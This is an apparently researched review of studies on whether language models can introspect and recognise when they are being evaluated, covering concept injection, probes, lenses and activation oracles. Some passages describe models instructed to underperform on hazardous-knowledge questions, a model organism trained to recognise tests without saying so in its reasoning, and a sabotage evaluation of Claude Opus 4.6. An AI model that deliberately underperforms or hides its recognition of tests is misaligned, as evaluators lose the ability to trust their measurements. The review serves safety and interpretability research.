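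The written ratings hardly varied. When the model always gave its most probable digit, it used only 1.1 to 3.9 different values on average, depending on the state. From the fourth turn on, its focus rating was the same in all 40 conversations. Martorell therefore also calculated a weighted rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

weighted rating = Σ (digit × probability of that digit)

Suppose a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 60% and the digit 8 a probability of 40%. It writes 7, but its weighted rating is 7.4. If the probabilities shift to 52% and 48%, it still writes 7, while the weighted rating rises to 7.48.

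The weighted ratings had an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits, compared with at most 1.1 bits for the written ones. Random numbers would vary too, so Martorell checked the weighted ratings' accuracy with a linear probe for each state, built from the model's activations when it was instructed to be, for example, happy or sad. Each probe read the model's latest reply, before the rating question appeared. The probe readings correlated with the weighted ratings at 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. For random directions in the activations, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17. For some of these states the written rating never changed, so a tester who read only the digits would have found no self-knowledge.

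Steering the model along a probe's direction also moved its ratings the expected way, even though the conversation text stayed the same. The ratings therefore depended on more than the text. But this does not show that the model examined its own state, because steering that makes cheerful language more likely could also make a cheerful rating more likely.

In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation rose to 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but it disappeared for impulsivity and turned negative for focus. Steering along the impulsivity probe moved that model's ratings the wrong way. Martorell left this case and a similar one out of the average for each model size, reasoning that the probe might be poor or the model unable to report the state. If the model was unable to report it, leaving these cases out overstates its introspection.

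### Following the "yes" through the layers

A language model multiplies its top-layer activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of a lower layer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because the most probable form in a middle layer may differ from the one the model finally writes.

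The researchers had injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, but no signal for "yes" appeared until about layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across their prompts, including the plain one that almost always led the model to answer "no".

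To measure how well the layers identified the injected concept, the researchers used *mutual information*, which expresses how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking out one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The formula compares how often each concept and answer occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

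mutual information = Σ P(concept, answer) × log₂ [P(concept, answer) ÷ (P(concept) × P(answer))]

If the answers had nothing to do with the concepts, every fraction in square brackets would be 1 and the total would be 0. The best prompt gives 1.66 bits at layer 62, which is like narrowing nine concepts down to about three. The accurate description gives 0.61 bits, which leaves about six candidates. With the introspection document, it gives 1.05 bits, which leaves just over four.

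The results behind these averages varied widely between concepts. With the accurate description and the introspection document, the layer 62 probability was 99.7% for "programming" when that was the injected concept, and 95.6% for "truth". But both also got high probabilities when other concepts were injected, and their averages over all nine injected concepts were 43% and 32%. "Cats" and "bread" got less than 0.5% even when they were injected. Mutual information also scores consistent mistakes, such as always answering "cats" for bread and "bread" for cats, as highly as correct answers.

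Lederman and Mahowald object that such readouts show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The objection applies less to the "yes" signal. A vector for bread should leave traces of bread in later layers, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce a "yes" unless something in the model connects the injection to the question.

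### Facts a model holds but doesn't produce

Factual questions allow a stricter test of probes because the right answers are known. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models hold more facts than they express. They paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one, and measured the model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. This measure works with any way of scoring answers, whether it uses the model's output or its activations.

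Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and collected 1,000 answers per question from each model. They scored each answer by the probability that the model would generate it, with and without a correction for length, and by the probability that the model would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They also trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones.

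One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B's most probable answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability of "True" got five pairs right, and ranking them by the probe's score got all eight. Across all three models and four kinds of question, the probe did better than the other scores, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

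For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet when the researchers added it to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The probe probably didn't learn these facts itself, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions and took care to keep the tested facts out of its training data. The correct answers it learned from were also the model's own first choices, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked a never-produced answer low.

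However, whether knowledge counts as hidden depends on what the probe is compared with. By the researchers' definition, the probe must beat every score that uses only the model's output probabilities, of which they tried three. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better in every case than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, and this explains why Llama's gap was so small. Better questions might narrow the gap further. The probe also had an easier task than the model, because it only had to recognise a right answer in a list, not come up with one. When the probe chose among the answers the models had actually given, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

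### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that the activations differ between two kinds of case, but not that the model uses the difference. The probe may have learned to do the task itself. For example, a flexible classifier that can read a passage's words from the activations could learn to recognize tests even if the model had never distinguished them from other passages.

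Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is reading information from the model or learning the task itself. The tester trains the same kind of probe on a *control task* with arbitrary labels, such as a random category for every word in the vocabulary. The model can't have learned these categories, so any success must come from the probe learning them. If the probe does much better on the real task than on the control task, the activations probably already contained the information in an accessible form, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

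Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used simpler controls in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). For each of six training datasets, they trained a probe on each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The best probe from each dataset had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83 on a task from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The one they chose for further work scored 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction, 0.58 for prompt length and 0.60 for the number of special characters in the prompt.

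These figures slightly overstate the probes' performance, because the researchers picked the best of 80 layers by its score on that same task but made no such selection for the random direction. There are also surface cues besides length and special characters. Prompts that the probe classed as tests often had more formatting, and it gave test-like readings for some maths questions from real users. The probe may have detected whether a prompt looked like a test rather than whether the model believed it was being tested.

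To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment restored 83% of the lost accuracy, while steering along the probes' directions restored less than 5%. Perhaps the model doesn't use the information the probes read, but the steering may also have been too weak. The researchers tried only two strengths in each direction, and Le and colleagues found in their work on hidden abilities that performance did not change for the first half of a shift and then jumped.

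### Readers that answer in words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These "oracles" were demonstrated on a model that had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it. From that model's activations, an oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word.

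*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can succeed by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. Part of the standard training encourages this by having the oracle predict the words before or after the activations it receives. Suppose a tester asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested. The oracle could reconstruct a multiple-choice question and answer "yes" because such questions usually come from tests, whether or not the model held that belief.

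The *Jacobian Lens* corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which gives unreadable results in earlier layers because they encode information differently from the top layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the top layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then apply the model's usual last step:

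word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × activations))

Here *norm* rescales the activations, W is the matrix that turns them into word scores, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one context, which leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. The basic version of the lens works only for concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary.

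Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the final layers, abstract concepts give way to whatever the model is about to output. This might help explain the late drop in the "yes" signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a drop that otherwise looks like trained denial. Information about which concept had been injected also dropped in the last layers. The answer in that task was a number from a list, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had removed the option of denying an injection before calculating the result.

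Some evidence indicates that models use the representations the Jacobian Lens reads. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This result concerns the representations as a group, so it doesn't show that a model acted on any particular word in the lens.

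### Testing the readouts on a model that marks tests

Researchers can check these tools prompt by prompt on the model trained to print a section sign (§) when it recognises a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose "X100" models add the sign to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model on edited examples to stop mentioning tests or the marker in its reasoning. This mostly worked, though on some benchmarks up to 20% of its reasoning texts still contained a remark that a question looked like a test.

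With a system prompt that identified it as an X100, the model marked 99.7% of its answers on the knowledge test MMLU and 14.8% of its answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' messages. The rate fell below 1% on every benchmark when the prompt also told the model it was not being evaluated. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the rate on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 5% to 94%.

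Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian Lens by words related to evaluation or deployment, and an Activation Oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. They built every readout on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the marker meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best readout of each kind just before the model began reasoning, when all three kinds worked best.

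| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with or without test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Harmful tasks with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No readout did well on all four sets, and on the last set none was clearly better than guessing. The results for reasoning problems are less impressive than they look, because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the marker on its own with an AUROC of 0.97. Without the reasoning problems, the medians would be about 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. Even these figures overstate performance, because they come from whichever readout of each kind performed best.

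The oracle's training added little. When the researchers asked the original model the same question about the activations, the median was 0.36. Reversing its answers would have given about 0.64, slightly better than the oracle, though a tester would need to know in advance to reverse them. With the best of the 18 ways of asking, the original model reached 0.58 without reversal.

### Whether the marker is a fair standard

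These scores are evidence against the readouts only if the marker reliably shows when the model recognises a test. There is good evidence that it does for one kind of recognition. The marked model used the marker on 72% of the prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that the question looked like a test, and on 17% of the others. But it used the marker on only 11% of the prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to evaluate it, compared with 24% of the rest. A readout that picked up this kind of suspicion would therefore have scored lower.

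Whether the marker appears also depends on the model's habit of printing it. On the four sets of prompts in the table, between 12% and 38% of answers lacked the marker even when the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated. In a set of simulated office scenarios, which looked unlike the training examples, more than 99% lacked it. The model had presumably understood the system prompt in these cases too. Because the marker is an output, it can fail to reflect what the model knows, just as a spoken denial can. Even a perfect readout of recognition might therefore score well below 1 when measured against the marker.

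The scores may also be low because fine-tuning moved the relevant information to other directions in the activations, where readouts built on the original model would not find it. Probes trained on the marked model might do better, but they could also learn to predict a section sign instead of the recognition behind it. Another possibility is that the readings were taken too early, before the model had started to reason and recognised the test. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since the probes' scores on WildChat and Triggers fell to near chance later in the reasoning.

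Donnelly and colleagues note that they studied only one model and one training recipe. They regard it as an easy case because the model responds to obvious cues and openly shows that it recognizes a test by using the marker. The experiment is good evidence that current readouts can miss a model's recognition of a test, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked the information or that better readouts couldn't find it.

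The 0.82 that Nguyen and colleagues report does not contradict these results, because they labelled each prompt by where it came from. Under their labels, a maths problem from a real user counts as real use even if the model takes it for a test. A probe that responds to formatting can therefore score well without detecting what the model has recognised on a given prompt. Donnelly and colleagues also tried four probes built from contrasting statements, such as one telling the model it is talking to a real user and another telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. These had median scores of only 0.45 to 0.56. Their best probe came from the original model's reasoning about whether it was being tested.

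One of the four directions that failed as probes still affected how often the marker appeared. Its median AUROC as a predictor was 0.49, no better than guessing. Yet adding it to the model's activations raised the share of marked answers on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the opposite way lowered the share on WildChat from 15% to 1%. Nguyen and colleagues had found the reverse in other directions, which distinguished tests from real use but hardly changed the model's behaviour. A tester who checked only prediction or only steering would therefore have missed one of these two kinds of direction.

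## Controls that test whether the success is real

Most of the errors described so far made models look less self-aware than they were, but some researchers worry more about overstating self-awareness. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and that someone who seems to sense what they have memorised may only be reacting to how familiar it looks. They ask for the same caution with language models.

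*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the same experiments, adds that ordinary training gives a model no obvious reason to introspect. A model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and looking at its own activations would hardly help with that. Even a model that could introspect might not do so when writing the assistant's lines, because "I" referred to somebody else in nearly all the text it has seen. The essay doesn't rule out introspection but recommends looking for more ordinary explanations first. An injected vector might simply make the model inclined to talk about something, just as people who are asked whether they feel pain and then pinched can say "ouch" without examining the sensation.

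### What an outsider could work out

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) proposes that a model has privileged access only if its reports about itself are more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. The standard limits computation because a model's activations follow entirely from its weights and input, so anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing time could work out every fact about them.

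Song and colleagues tested this with *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks a model's less likely words. Comsa and Shanahan had suggested that a model introspects if it can identify the temperature from its own text. But high-temperature text is visibly erratic, so an outsider can identify it too. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* reports that Song and colleagues found models could no longer tell the temperatures apart when the prompt asked for "crazy" text, and judged their own text no better than that of other models. According to the essay, temperature is a poor test anyway, because a model can't directly look up the word probabilities it produced earlier and crazy text is hard for anyone to judge.

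Singh and colleagues applied a similar standard to two experiments in which models predict labels drawn from their own activations. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads short descriptions of actions, each with one of two labels, and has to label new ones. The labels come either from a linear probe trained to recognise ethical violations or from a direction in which the model's activations vary a lot between sentences. Models predicted the labels well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection. However, a model could do just as well by noticing that one label goes with cruel acts and the other with kind ones.

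Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the probe. The new probe still measured something definite in the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle predict its readings. But those readings no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For the other kind of label, the researchers trained probes on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. These probes did at least as well as the models.

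The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted facts the model had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in the model's activations, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on only the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), without the surrounding sentence. The table gives accuracy when all three levels are equally common, so guessing would score 33%.

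| Predicting how strongly the activations represent | The model | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer, Llama 3 70B | 47% | 49% |
| The false answer, Llama 3 70B | 39% | 51% |
| The true answer, Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 53% |
| The false answer, Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 50% |

The comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from at least 450 examples and the model from 30, but this doesn't undermine the argument. If two names alone are enough to predict the label, a model doesn't show privileged access by predicting it.

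The shuffled labels show that the models' original success could have come from the meaning of the sentences. But the models' failure on the shuffled labels doesn't show that they lack access to their activations. A model had to pick out an arbitrary direction among thousands from at most a few hundred labelled sentences, and it might fail at this even if it could report the same state when asked in an easier way.

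### A thought planted in the text

In concept injection, the text is the same with and without an injection, so an outsider can't use it to tell whether one occurred. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the standard of privileged access, but they dispute Lindsey's conclusion. If every trial is either normal or injected, then "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of the two the model has detected.

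The researchers added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". Just before the usual explanation of the experiment, they tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, without directly changing its activations. They used 32 concepts, such as sushi, justice and Zurich, with 500 gaslight samples and 250 injection samples for each concept. For injections, they searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected them best.

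In one version of the test, the model could say only whether or not there was an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false positives and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials, where the prompt had been manipulated instead. In the other version, the prompt explained that a third of the trials would contain an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked the model which it was. Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three options. Under a second wording, Llama-3.1-70B divided the real injections about evenly between "injection" and "manipulated prompt".

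Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Lindsey had already suggested a similar mechanism, a detector that responds when activations deviate from what is expected in context. Lindsey's most mundane explanation is that models have several separate circuits, each supporting one narrow kind of introspection, and that some of them may rely on processes that aren't introspective at all.

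The two-option version is weak evidence for the objection. Telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi does, loosely speaking, put a thought into its mind, and the model had no better answer available than "injection". The three-option version is fairer, but the models' failure there is odd because the manipulation was visible in the prompt. A model with no introspection could have recognised the gaslight trials by reading, yet Llama-3.1-70B did not do so reliably. Whatever kept it from using the visible text may also have kept it from using information about its activations.

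The layer where the vector is injected may matter too. An earlier version of the paper lists layer 2 of 80 as the best layer for Llama-3.1-70B in both tests. Activations that early in the model still largely represent individual words, so adding a vector there may be much like changing the text. Lindsey's best results came from injecting about two thirds of the way through the model. Nobody has shown that a model confuses text with an injection less often at that depth, but it is the obvious depth to test.

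*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses pictures to separate what a model sees from what is injected. A model that can process images is given a picture, sometimes with an injected concept, and must report the picture's main object and any injected thought on separate lines. Some prompts add that an injected thought is separate from the image, and some reverse the order of the answers. A baseline injects the concept but asks only about the picture, which shows whether the injection changes what the model reports seeing.

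### Detecting something without knowing what

A model could also notice an injection without having access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald looked at what their two models named when they claimed a detection but got the concept wrong. Qwen3-235B did this 4,733 times, and in 3,542 cases it said "apple". Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, such as "boat" for "ship". But the lenient grader counted such near misses as correct, so the wrong guesses couldn't have included many of them. That leniency doesn't as easily explain why so many wrong guesses were "apple".

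The timing also suggests that Qwen first detects that something is off, and that the vector then pushes it towards the right word while it is writing. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while right ones came after about 15 words when the injection was in layer 20 and after about 43 when it was in layer 35. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

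This doesn't fit easily with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that Qwen-32B could pick the concept from a list after they had removed the vector. The model answered with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say "truth" could not have produced the answer. In all 24 prompting conditions, the late-layer readout carried at least 0.52 bits of information about which of the nine concepts had been injected. But choosing among nine named options is easier than producing one word out of thousands. Lederman and Mahowald's objection that traces of a concept can persist unrecognised also applies here.

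Qwen sometimes answered "yes" when Lederman and Mahowald asked it about things that could not be true. With an injection in layer 30 at the highest strength, it said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, which it never did without an injection. Some of the "yes" answers to the real question, whether Qwen had an injected thought, must therefore come from a greater general willingness to say "yes" under this kind of prompt. This can't explain all of them, because Qwen said "yes" to that question more often than to the false ones.

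In one control, researchers showed an injected model the transcript of an experiment on another model and asked whether that other model had received a thought. The injected model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At some early layers it answered yes far more often about itself. The first version of the paper took this as a sign that the model had direct access to its own state, but the researchers later changed their minds.

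The prompt about the other model was also much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote an equally long prompt that asked the model about itself, it also made few claims of detection at the early layers, so much of the gap had come from length. With a short prompt about another model, false claims became far more common, though they often remained rarer than the model's claims about itself. Lederman and Mahowald think the remaining gap supports direct access, but they trust it less than they did because it depends on delicate wording and an unfamiliar dialogue format.

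### What survives the controls

Models still report injections when the prompt gives them no reason to invent one, which counts against the sceptics' simplest explanation, that the reports come from an urge to talk about the injected concept. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, whose author had suggested a prompt of this kind to Lindsey, takes the result as evidence against its own explanation. It also warns that an injection can disrupt a model in many ways, and that nobody should be confident about which one changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

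Another simple explanation is that some concept vectors point towards "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this by reversing vectors. If a direction raises detection only because it points towards "yes", the opposite direction should point towards "no". Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led to a report, compared with 3.2% for concepts that the model detected badly. A single "yes" direction can't produce this result, but a detector of irregularity could, because it would respond to an injection in either direction. The result therefore fits Singh and colleagues' explanation rather well.

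Some evidence also suggests that models detect more than their answers indicate. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" far more than on control trials. Injection mostly had no such effect, or had the opposite effect, on ordinary questions whose answer is "no".

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result. Ferrara altered the internals of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The controls were sham trials in which nothing was altered, random changes meant to do equal damage, and a copy of the model that saw only the visible output. Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

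Ferrara also ran two checks that most studies with negative results lack. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials under the same procedure, so the scoring could detect success. Linear probes recognised the changes with 96% and 75% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength, so information about the changes was present inside those models. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report.

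Even this result depends on whether one looks at the model's yes-or-no answers or its confidence. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but it was noticeably less confident when Ferrara had altered it, and its confidence separated real from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. The trained model proves that the procedure can register a good answer, but not that the question could draw out any self-knowledge an untrained model has.

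### One model, two results

Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiments, but it reached 88.6% accuracy in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments. The two groups did quite different things to the model.

| | Singh and colleagues | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the vector | One at a time | 26 to 53 together, out of 80 |
| Text under the vector | The closing question | The whole first message and the short reply |
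| Vector during the question | Active | Removed |
| Background document | None | None, or one of five |
| Answer | A number that the model writes | Probability of "yes" after "The answer is" |
| Concepts | 32 | 9 |
| Trials with manipulated text | Yes | No |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% when the prompt included the introspection document and 55% without any document. The 55% should be compared with Singh and colleagues' result, because they gave the model no document either. On this comparison, the two groups nearly agree that the model shows little or nothing when simply asked.

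The difference between the groups can't be attributed to the document alone, because their injections also differed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected into 28 layers and over a much longer text, which the document made longer still. Singh and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which the model did best, but according to the earlier version of their paper, this was layer 2 at the weakest strength they tried, so their search probably found no setting that worked. The two papers use different scales for strength, so one can't tell whether Singh and colleagues' injections were too weak.

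Singh and colleagues' failure to find detection in this model is therefore poor evidence that the model can't detect injections, and they don't claim that it is. But the 88.6% result doesn't resolve their main objection, which is based on other models that did report injections but confused them with manipulated text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues never gave Qwen2.5-72B a manipulated text to confuse with an injection. Adding gaslight trials to their set-up, with and without the document that helps the model detect injections, would test whether the document also helps it tell injections from manipulated text.

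### Two gains recalculated

The two best-known gains from better elicitation look quite different once one calculates d′. The first is the effect of the introspection document on Qwen-32B, for which d′ can be calculated by treating the average probabilities of "yes" as rates.

| Qwen-32B, accurate framing | No document | Introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.8% |
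| z(detection rate) | −2.75 | −0.26 |
| z(false positive rate) | −2.88 | −2.41 |
| Discriminability d′ | 0.13 | 2.15 |
| Criterion c | 2.81 | 1.33 |

The document also made the model more biased toward saying yes, lowering the criterion by about 1.5, but the rise in d′ accounts for most of the new detections. Because the starting rates of 0.2% and 0.3% are rounded, the true starting d′ could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.3, but the gain is large across that range.

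In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the second gain came from removing the refusal direction in Gemma3-27B, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The final d′ is about 1.8 (0.35 + 1.45). The starting d′ can't be calculated from a false-positive rate of zero, so the usual correction counts half a false positive instead of none, and the result depends on the number of control trials.

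| Control trials without a false positive | Corrected rate | Starting d′ | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1.9 | about 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 2.5 | −0.7 |

With about 430 control trials, the removal would have left discriminability unchanged. With fewer, discriminability would appear to improve, and with many more, it would appear to decline. In every case the criterion fell steeply, from between 1.8 and 2.5 to about 0.55. The rates alone therefore show that the altered model says yes on much less evidence, but not that its evidence is better.

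If d′ was already 1.3 or more, the original detection rate of 10.8% understated what the model could distinguish, because the model was cautious about reporting detections. But it would be wrong to describe the extra 53 percentage points as new sensitivity. The d′ of Ferrara's trained model shows how much the result can depend on the correction for perfect scores. Its value of 5.15 is exactly what 100 successes out of 100 and no false positives out of 100 produce after each count is adjusted by half a trial. With the same correction, a perfect record over 1,000 trials of each kind would give about 6.6.

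Both calculations also pool many concepts, and d′ assumes that the evidence on injection trials varies around a single average. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 1%, detects a fifth of all concepts 90% of the time, and reports the rest only 1% of the time. Its overall detection rate is about 19%, which gives a d′ of 1.4. But d′ is 3.6 for the concepts it detects and 0 for the others, so the pooled figure isn't accurate for any of them. If a new prompt made another fifth of the concepts detectable, the pooled d′ would rise, which could be mistaken for a general increase in sensitivity.

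Gemma3-27B always detects some concepts and never detects others. Qwen-32B's average of 39.9% could mean that it detects each of the nine concepts about 40% of the time, or that it detects some almost always and the rest almost never. The false positive rate comes from a single fixed text without a vector, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer if a few words changed. Separate figures for each concept and control trials with varied wording would make the results more informative.

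### Monitoring a state and using it

Some of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues use it in a strong sense, in which a model introspects only if it forms a second-order representation. This is a representation of something about another of its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this with computer programs, which all use the values in their memory, though only some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use a weak sense, in which it is enough that a report is accurate, that the internal state causes it, and that an outsider without special access couldn't produce it.

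A simple mechanism could satisfy one of the two senses without the other. Suppose a model printed "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed some limit. This mechanism could detect injections reliably, and the state would directly cause the report. Singh and colleagues would not count this as monitoring, because nothing in the model represents its state as a state. The mechanism would still matter to anyone trying to alter the model without being detected.

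Nearly all the controls address the practical question of whether information about a model's own states can reach its answers and behaviour. Whether the model monitors those states in the strong sense is a separate, philosophical question.

| Control | What a model must do to pass | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sham trials | Say yes more often after a real change | Practical |
| Unrelated or absurd questions | Keep its other answers the same | Practical |
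| Outside observer, or a probe on the input | Know more than the input reveals | Practical, and a precondition for the strong sense |
| Manipulated text | Tell an injection from a suggestion in the prompt | Practical: what the signal is about |
| Naming the concept | Report the content as well as the disturbance | Practical: how much information gets through |
| Disabling parts of the model | Lose the report while the ordinary task survives | Philosophical |

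Singh and colleagues explicitly say that the manipulated-text control doesn't settle the philosophical question. A model could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from, much as a person can have a tune in their head and not know whether they heard it that morning. A model could also tell injections from text by learning some distinguishing feature of injected vectors, without monitoring its states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly reply that a manipulated prompt changes the activations too, so a model that confuses one with an injection may have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause.

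Singh and colleagues argue that no score on a behavioural test can settle the philosophical question, because a first-order process could produce the same answers. They want evidence from inside the model of a separate process that takes the model's own representations as its subject, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. The gates in Gemma3-27B affect the report, but a gate that closes when enough features respond to a disturbance might be just an elaborate version of the rule about size. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only the weak sense for their results and say that nothing they found requires the strong one.

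## Recognising a test: what different measures say about released models

In concept injection, researchers know on each trial whether there was anything to detect. They don't know whether a released model has recognised a test, so they rely on indirect measures of evaluation awareness, which can give conflicting results for the same model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of test interactions, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation without being asked in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

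### Mentioning a test and recognising one

The institute spent three working days testing an early copy of Opus 4.6 for signs that it would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic included the findings in its *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety published with the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the institute's method, in which the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. They treat a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so.

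The institute gave the models two tasks to measure ability. In one, a model judged whether a single interaction was an evaluation. In the other, it saw two conversations and had to pick out the evaluation.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an evaluation unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
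| Picks the evaluation out of a pair | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the least aware of the three models when judged by mentions alone, but the most aware by both of the other measures.

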